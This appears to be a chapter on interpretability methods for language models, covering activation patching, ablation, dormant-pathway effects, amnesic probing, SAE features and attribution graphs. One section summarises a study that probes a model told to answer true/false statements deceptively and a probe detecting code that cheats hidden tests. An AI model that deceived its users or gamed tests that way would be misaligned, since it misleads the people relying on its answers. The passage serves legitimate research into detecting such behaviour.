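Activation patching affects only what differs between two prompts, whereas ablating a feature removes its contribution to every aspect of the task. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows which parts deal with the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows which parts select the fact to recall about the landmark.

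Patching misses whatever the two prompts share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts of the network that distinguish the two politicians, but not parts that establish that the answer should be a country. A feature with an activation of 0.5 on both prompts has no patching effect, however much the answer depends on it.

Pairing John's prompt with one in which he wants to go dancing would test what separates "sad" from "happy", but it would not isolate bereavement, because dozens of features for mood and company would also differ. To test the weak "mourning" activation, the researcher needs a second prompt in which John is just as sad and just as keen to be alone, but nothing hints at a death. Each feature's difference between the two prompts then has a narrower meaning, although the difference between their margins may be small.

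### Contrast and level

Even in a very simple network, patching and ablation measure different quantities. Suppose a feature has activation f on a prompt and f′ on its partner, and that the margin changes by s for each unit of activation. Copying the partner's value into the prompt changes the margin by

s (f′ − f)

while ablating the feature changes it by

−s f

The effect of patching a feature depends on how much its activation differs between the prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one of them. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for any computation in which separate parts add their contributions to the stream and the output is a linear function of the result. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other.

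For weak features, the gap can be very large. Let the "mourning" feature have an activation of 0.3 on John's prompt, with a sensitivity of 0.3, and let the margin of "sad" over "happy" be 2. In a second prompt, John has just come back from a funeral, and the feature is at 8. These numbers are again invented:

| Intervention on John's prompt | Change in activation | New margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
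| Copy the value from the funeral prompt | +7.7 | 4.31 |
| Copy the value from a prompt where the feature is at zero | −0.3 | 1.91 |
| Ablate the feature | −0.3 | 1.91 |

The funeral patch multiplies the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" by ten. The feature's original activation had raised that ratio by only about 9 per cent. The patch is good evidence that the feature can promote "sad", but nearly all of its effect comes from the funeral prompt. When the feature is at zero on the partner prompt, patching is the same as ablation.

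Khemais also constructs a case in which patching and ablation give opposite results. The margin is the sum of two parts, each −0.5 on the prompt and 1 on its partner, so the margins are −1 and 2. Copying either part from the partner raises the prompt's margin to 0.5 and reverses the answer. Ablating either part raises the margin only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher using only one method would therefore reach a different conclusion about whether each part is decisive, depending on the method chosen.

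Khemais's experiments are all on small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. In the main one, a network with four layers looks up a value in a short list, and a marker tells it whether the token on display is the right key or a stand-in for it. Patching one MLP output gave a median recovery of 1.043 over 20 pairs and changed the answer in 85 per cent of trials. Ablating the weights that produced this output left the answer correct on 57 per cent of inputs. (In the additive theory, a recovery above 1 means that the other parts differ between the prompts in the opposite direction.)

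The theory assumes that deleting one part leaves the others unchanged, which is false when a later part uses the output of an earlier one. Across 39 ablations of one or more parts, the simplified model predicted the networks' answers less accurately the more the parts interacted, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais leaves tests on a real pretrained model to a companion paper. Even without experiments, the arithmetic shows that a large patching effect does not imply a large ablation effect.

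### A patch that works through a silent unit

The funeral patch at least changes a feature that was active on John's prompt. A patch can also produce the expected answer through a part of the network that was silent. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. Here is a version with one sign changed. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

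0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also carries x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 has a large output weight, but its activation is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit dormant.

Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes units 1 and 2, from a source with x = −1 into a base with x = 1:

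1. The base state is (1, 0, 1), and its value along v is 1/√2. The source state is (−1, 0, −1), and its value along v is −1/√2.
2. The patch adds the difference between these values, −√2, times v. This equals (−1, −1, 0).
3. The new state is (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

The output is −1, exactly as if the patch had replaced the signal in unit 3. But unit 3 still has its original value of 1. The patch read a difference from unit 1, which has no effect, and wrote part of it into unit 2, which is normally silent. Other patches on the same base show how unusual this is:

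| What the researcher patches | New hidden state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Unit 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, both in full | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Patching the two units in full has no effect, but patching one direction within them changes the answer completely. Ablating the same direction would not reveal the problem, because it turns the base state into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and gives an output of 0, the same output as ablating unit 3. The attribution score is also misleading. The value along v is 1/√2 and the sensitivity is √2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole output.

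### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers in later layers use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads and has no known role in the task.

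The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. They searched for one direction that carried the position signal in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful patch should make the model answer "John".

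| What they patched | Average reduction in the margin of "Mary" over "John" | Prompts where the preference reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
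| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results have the same pattern as the three-unit network. Patching along the MLP direction had a substantial effect, but removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of it. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream had a large effect in all three versions. When the researchers searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, the margin fell further than with the original MLP direction. A search can therefore find a direction that affects the output even in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

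Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that the larger GPT-2 XL knew and searched for MLP directions that would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the fact. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that each such patch has an equivalent small edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing layers that did not seem to store it.

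They expect the effect to be common, but their argument is informal. An MLP often has about four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions, so many directions in those units cannot affect the stream, while others could write almost anything into it. If an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the stream, some of its hidden directions will probably reflect their signal without affecting the output, and others could reproduce the signal but normally do not. A search for a direction with the right effect can find one that combines the two kinds.

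Makelov and colleagues want more evidence than a changed answer after patching. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. They also check whether the effect survives without the part of the direction that later components cannot read, and which components write to the direction during ordinary runs. For the residual-stream direction, only the heads already known to send the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders. The MLP wrote almost the same value for both orders until the researchers patched it.

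### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call a successful patch through a dormant pathway an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such results as "simply discoveries about distributed representations". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

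Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine explanation. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along unit 3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output to 5, but when Wu and colleagues patch along the remainder, the output rises only to 1.8. The test therefore also classifies the genuine direction as an illusion.

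The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. Its length is about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this example rescaling closes it. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the base state (1, 0, 1), which gives an output of exactly 5. The remainder of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects its single output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, although it might in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

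Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about how to divide up a hidden state. They describe the toy network as computing x − x + x. The state (x, 0, x) is the sum of three vectors:

(x/2)(1, 1, 0) + (x/2)(1, −1, 0) + x(0, 0, 1)

The three directions contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this description, the direction (1, 1, 0) did contribute in the original run, and a second direction cancelled its contribution. In the unit-by-unit description, units 1 and 2 contributed nothing. Both descriptions give the right output, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either.

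The meaning of the experimental results is also disputed. Wu and colleagues consider the 4.2 per cent reversal rate a failure to find any relevant structure, since they often get much higher rates on other tasks. They point out that a margin can halve without visibly changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average margin in GPT-2 was about 3.3, so removing 46.7 per cent of it would take "Mary" from 27 times as likely as "John" to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one MLP when several heads share the real signal.

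In the factual recall experiment, the researchers trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer, and probably fails on other facts. Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. So the factual recall results are good evidence that a narrow search can find a misleading direction, but weaker evidence about directions trained on many examples.

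The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 small experiment and got reversal rates of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a direction represents a piece of information if patching along it has the right effect but the network normally produces that effect another way.

### Patching a weak feature

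A successful patch shows how a weakly active feature's direction can affect the output, but it doesn't show what the feature did in the original run. This is true whichever side is right about the word "illusion". To measure the effect of an activation of 0.3, a researcher has to start from the original run and remove that activation, preferably by replacing it with a lower value from a matched prompt.

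SAE features should be less prone to dormant pathways than directions found by searching for an effect on the output, because SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely. In the three-unit network, every hidden state lies on the line through (1, 0, 1), so SAE training would not favor the direction (1, 1, 0). Many SAEs are also trained on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider patching safer. SAE features lose some of this advantage if a researcher patches thousands of them and reports only the one with the largest effect, because the researcher is then also selecting for an effect on the output.

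An SAE can also cause a problem because it reads a feature with the encoder row but writes it along the decoder direction. In an extreme case, a feature in the three-unit network might read unit 1 but write to unit 2. Its activation is 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1. Copying the value of 1 into the run with x = −1 changes the state from (−1, 0, −1) to (−1, 1, −1) and the output from −1 to 1. Training would normally prevent such a severe mismatch, because the feature would reconstruct the state badly. A slight mismatch is more plausible, and it matters most when spillover from an unrelated concept activates the feature, because the patch then writes the labelled concept into a run in response to the unrelated one.

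### Moving a computation to another prompt

Calling a component "addition" implies that it does more than affect one answer. If the component carries a request to add, copying its state into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this on attention heads that had already passed three easier tests.

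The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of prompt more than on the others, and then checked that a probe could identify the task from their activity. He also removed each head and put its clean activity back in the same prompt, to see whether performance recovered. Finally, he copied the head's activity into a prompt that required a different computation.

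One group of five heads in Qwen looked like a promising explanation of the model's answers about clock times. Removing the group lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing that head. Copying its activity from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer.

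In a control experiment, Quirke copied the head's activity from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, and the corresponding score rose by 1.338. The head was carrying general information about the source prompt's context, not an instruction to add. Without this control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like good evidence for an addition head.

Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads for which restoring activity on the prompt repaired most of the damage. None transferred its computation cleanly to the new prompt. Some had almost no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction, and others moved it no more than the controls did. In a separate experiment, Quirke took a direction in Qwen that distinguished addition from subtraction inside a longer calculation, such as (a + b) × c, and added it during generation. The model never switched from the addition answer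 to the subtraction answer, or the reverse, in 32 trials of each, although for this calculation the change strongly affected the output in only one of the two cases.

These failures do not prove that the models lack a transferable representation of the computation. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and tested attention heads, not MLPs or SAE features. He also checked whether his method could detect a known transferable state. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a small model trained for this purpose, the method overrode an explicit request in one of three training runs, and the other two runs had not formed a suitable state to test. Overriding an explicit request may be harder than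 filling in a missing one, and a weak feature copied at its natural strength would be even less likely to succeed.

A feature can contribute to a single answer even if it has no effect when copied into other prompts. For example, it may raise the margin of "Paris" on one prompt by interacting with the other features there. But if we explain an answer by claiming that the model was adding, or that it was considering a bereavement, we also make a claim about what the feature represents. A failed transfer with good controls is evidence against that claim, even when ablation has shown that the feature affects the answer.

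## Features that can be read but do not drive the answer

A feature correctly labeled "mourning" could be active on John's prompt without affecting any logit. This is common, because networks often carry information that the output does not depend on.

### How information can be present but unused

A network may carry information only because the input contained it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes were hardly more accurate on networks trained on sentences in both tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained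 word vectors the networks started with. In a related experiment with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent.

Later layers may also ignore the direction that carries the information. After the last layer this is easy to check. Apart from layer normalisation, the margin between tokens a and b is

m = (u_a − u_b) · h

where u_a and u_b are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. A feature whose direction is at right angles to u_a − u_b has no effect on this margin at any strength, yet a probe may read it perfectly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a case from the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B. Early in training, a probe could tell from the model's internal activity whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb did not yet reflect this. The choice improves once the activity or the output matrix changes so that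 the two directions line up.

Other features carry information that helps predict a later token. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural subject hardly matters for predicting "to" after "keys", but it determines the verb form "are". A researcher who removed a plural feature at "keys" and measured only the next token would probably find no effect.

A model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one can be read from its final layer. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value on 74 per cent of the trials the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2 per cent expected from guessing.

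Information can affect a model's output even when the model gives the wrong answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. A label Z is 0 or 1, and the model's two logits are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer. Yet Z can be read exactly from the second logit, and changing Z changes the margin between the logits by 1. A researcher who recorded only the answers would conclude that the model ignores Z.

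A more accurate probe cannot show whether a network uses what the probe reads. Similarly, ordinary prompts cannot distinguish two quantities that always have the same value. Guo and colleagues prove the general result that if the activity never varies along some direction across the observed prompts, the activations and outputs on those prompts do not determine how the network responds to a push along that direction.

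### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a way to test whether a network uses a property. They erase the property from the network's activity and check whether the network gets worse at its task:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every activity vector.
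3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always naming the most common class.
4. Let the rest of the network make its predictions from the altered vectors.

As a control, the researchers remove the same number of random directions. They also give the erased labels back to the network and retrain its last stage. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

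They applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent. The table shows four of the six properties they tested:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of naming the most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
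| Part of speech (coarse) | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt the model, although six is too few to establish much.

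In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's developers had done in training, BERT predicted 57.7 per cent of words correctly before they removed anything. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3 per cent. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden, but not when it can see the word.

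The effect also differs widely between types of word, which an average over all words doesn't show. When the word was hidden, erasing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

A null result can also mean that the erasure failed. The method removes only the information a linear classifier can detect, and later layers can sometimes reconstruct the property from what remains. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers but left the word visible in the input, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

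The method may also remove too much. To erase grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a way to erase the linear information about a property in a single step, removing at most as many dimensions as there are labels. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment, the original method had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, but a classifier could still partly read the property. The original method's largest effect was at layer 6, while LEACE's was mainly at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE passed control tests that the original method failed.

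Redundancy is less of a problem for amnesic probing than for ablating a single SAE feature, because amnesic probing tries to erase all linear information about a concept. If erasing all linear information about bereavement does not change the answer, that is much better evidence that the answer did not depend on that information than if ablating the "mourning" feature does not change it.

### A truth probe and the features behind it

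*Decodability is Not Causality* combines a probe with SAE features. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged factual statements as "True" or "False" while instructed to answer deceptively. At the last prompt token, a single direction w in the layer 20 residual stream separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at that layer in two ways. One ranking used |w · dᵢ|, the alignment of a feature's decoder direction with the probe. The other used the average sensitivity of the True/False margin to the feature, regardless of sign. These two quantities can differ a great deal, as in this invented example:

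| Feature | Activation | Alignment with the probe | Sensitivity of the margin | Drop in the probe's reading if removed | Drop in the margin if removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Q | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Someone who explained the probe's reading by its best-aligned feature would choose P, but Q contributes far more to the answer.

In Gemma, the top 16 features of the two rankings had only 2 in common, and the top 200 had 22. That is still many more than chance, which would give 0.02 and 2.4. To get larger groups for ablation, the researchers took features that appeared in both of two longer lists:

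| Features removed | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| 16 shared by both lists | 13% |
| 54 shared by both lists | 27% |
| Probe-only (high on the probe's list but not on the margin's) | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading by a relative 0.24, while removing the shared features changed it by 0.05. So the features that most affected the reading were not the ones that most affected the answer.

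Activation strength was a poor predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.07 across features. Removing the 16 shared features took away 5.7 per cent of the length of the residual-stream vector on average. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe took away 13.9 per cent but changed only about half as many answers.

Ranking features by sensitivity alone also did poorly, as removing the top 16 changed only 5 per cent of answers. Neither this ranking nor the one by alignment accounts for activation, so some of the chosen features may have been almost inactive on the prompts, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A third selection combined alignment with activation, and removing its 16 features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, close to the 18.1 per cent changed by removing the whole probe direction. The model's answers therefore depend on the direction that the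 probe reads. The study's negative result concerns the shortcut of explaining that direction by the features most closely aligned with it.

The shared features' advantage comes partly from how the researchers chose them, which was by the sensitivity of the same margin they then tested. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5 per cent, a much smaller gap. In the main experiment, probe-only features changed about six times as many answers as random ones, so they did have some effect. The study is a preprint, and its main result covers one model, one layer and one task.

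Removing the shared features also did not make the model truthful. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but its "True" answers also changed at a higher rate: about 12 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent of its "False" answers. The features seem to have made the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct.

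The researchers also tried to decompose a probe for cheating in code on a different model, Qwen3-8B. Cheating here means writing programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Only 26 per cent of the probe's reading survived in the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest was in the error ε. Removing the relevant features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the model's real activity. In such a case, the feature list omits most of what the probe reads, and ablating features can't show whether the model uses the omitted part.

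### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

A null result is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what information a task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings of brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The nesting depth, or number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), does not identify that type.

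The networks represented depth anyway. In the basic version of the task, a probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, explaining 44 per cent of the variance. In four harder versions, with more bracket types or deeper nesting, probes explained 71 to 89 per cent. Removing the depth direction from the networks for the harder versions did not reduce their accuracy.

The networks used attention to find the matching opening bracket. The attention head in the second layer gave that bracket about 98 per cent of its weight. In the harder versions, blocking this one link lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

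Sharma and colleagues also tested the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, which a probe could read less well. Removing the eight directions that carried most of this information lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Removing eight random directions lowered it by 49 points, presumably because random directions overlap with everything in the stream, including the bracket types.

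A test inside the attention head gave a very different result. An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. When the researchers removed directions found by their probes from the queries and keys, the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, nearly all of it. Some decodable directions therefore seem to help the head find the right bracket. The earlier removal may have missed this because the researchers had fitted the probes to the final layer's output, which is computed after attention. However, they compared the drop in weight only with the effect of removal from the stream, not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, which might also disrupt attention a lot.

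*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Probes could read many properties of the puzzle from the networks' activity, but removing the probes' directions did about as much damage as removing random ones. Changing a network's whole internal state had much larger effects. The networks may therefore use this information in a form that the probes' few directions don't capture.

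### Features that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that predict a model's mistakes also cause them. They used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Classifiers based on SAE activations at the end of the prompt predicted errors moderately well. Given one question the model got wrong and one it got right, they rated the first as more likely to be an error about 72 per cent of the time.

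A feature can predict errors for a trivial reason, such as responding to the letter "B" in a model that chooses B too often. The researchers therefore scored each feature on how much it depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording, and rejected those in the top fifth on any score. Of 81,304 candidates that did not require knowing the correct answer, 2,205 passed this and several other filters, and the researchers tested 55.

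They changed one feature at a time, by setting it to zero, setting it to its mean or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The output measure was the margin of the correct letter over the strongest wrong one. These are the combined results for changes made in the text of the question or of the options:

| | Selected features | Random active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of the change in the margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
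| Wrong answers that became correct | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The selected features had somewhat larger effects than random ones, but changing them did not make the model more accurate. In more than 41,000 interventions, 35 wrong answers became correct and 36 correct answers became wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, because the researchers tried five changes on each pair. The average signed change in the margin was close to zero. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for each intervention's size and context, the difference between selected and random features shrank from 0.041 to 0.021, with a confidence interval that included zero. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did.

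An adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method, found features that predicted errors slightly better and moved the margin by 1.76 on average. But it did not correct detectably more answers, and 95.5 per cent of its features failed the check for trivial causes. These features were also active on more than half of all prompts, compared with about one prompt in 750 for the other features, so the large shifts may have little to do with errors.

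A plausible explanation is that many of the features track question difficulty. The activations predicted the model's uncertainty across the options better than they predicted the margin of the correct answer. A feature that responds to difficult questions will predict errors, but setting it to zero does not give the model the missing knowledge.

The researchers tested each feature on up to ten prompts where it was most active, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about weak activations. But even the strongest activations rarely changed an answer, which makes weak activations of the same features an unpromising explanation of errors.

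### What "no effect on this output" leaves open

Even when redundancy and self-repair don't hide a feature's effect, a null result rules out only effects large enough to detect on the output the researcher measured. The feature may still affect a different output, the response to a different prompt, or a later token.

In the bracket networks, depth could affect an output that nobody measured. Sharma and colleagues scored their networks on whether they chose the right type of closing bracket when the opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. Depth is irrelevant to that choice, but it helps predict whether the string will open another bracket. The program that generated the strings always closed a bracket at the maximum depth and could end a string only at depth zero. A network that used depth to predict these events could lose that ability without its reported accuracy changing.

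Effects also vary between prompts. In the True/False study, removing 16 shared features changed 24 per cent of answers to affirmative statements about Spanish translations, but none of the answers to affirmative statements about which class an animal belongs to. Removing them changed 14 per cent of answers to negated animal statements. The researchers suggest that the model's margins were wider for some kinds of statement. Someone who tested only the affirmative animal statements might have concluded that the model does not use these features.

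A feature's effects on later tokens are the hardest to rule out, because attention can return to a token's activity at any later point in the text. One way to test for a delayed effect is to fix a longer continuation and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, with and without the feature. Suppose that removing the "mourning" feature from the word "feels" leaves the probability of "sad" unchanged, but lowers the total log-probability of the next words, "and has not slept since the funeral", from −14 to −16, making them about 7.4 times less likely. The feature would then help explain why the model went on to mention a funeral, but not why it wrote "sad".

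## Tracing features through the network to the answer

Ablation can show that a feature changed an answer, but not how. The "mourning" feature might raise the logit of "sad" directly. It might instead strengthen a feature for low mood a few layers later, and perhaps also something that favours "happy". An attribution graph maps these routes for a single prompt.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the best-known version of the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then used it to study how Haiku recalls facts, adds numbers and writes rhymes.

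### How to build the graph

An SAE breaks the activity at one point in a network into features, but it doesn't show how the next MLP turns those features into new ones. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a sum of a few features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

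Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

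The copy often gives a different answer from the original model, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every token and layer, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' reconstruction. Each of these differences becomes an error node in the graph. They also keep the attention patterns and the stream's rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes guarantee it however bad the features are.

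With attention and rescaling frozen, earlier features affect a later feature's score in a simple way. Each connection, or edge, from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

edge = a_s × w

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection. This has the same form as an attribution score, with another feature's score in place of the margin. The edges into a feature add up to its score, and the feature is active if the score passes its threshold. Here is an invented feature that promotes the word "Austin", on a prompt about the capital of Texas:

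| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of the input, ignoring signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas" | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 47% |
| "Capital city" | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 32% |
| A faint feature | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Error node | – | – | −0.4 | 12% |
| Total | | | 2.6 | 100% |

The weakly active feature contributes noticeably because its connection is strong. The error node contributes more, but nobody knows what it represents, and it has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

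A feature with a weak direct edge to the output can still affect the output through other features. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Suppressing this feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the year through its effect on later features.

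The graph therefore needs a measure that includes indirect routes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, as in the last column of the table. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplies half of the input to the logit, the faint feature's influence along this route is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. Its total influence is the sum over all routes. With the shares arranged in a matrix S, this is

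B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where S covers direct connections, S² covers routes of two steps, and so on.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

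For one prompt, they report how the graph changes as they vary the node threshold. The completeness score measures how much of the input to influential nodes comes from the nodes that remain in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from 137 nodes to 236 raises completeness by only 0.04, so each of those 99 extra nodes does very little alone.

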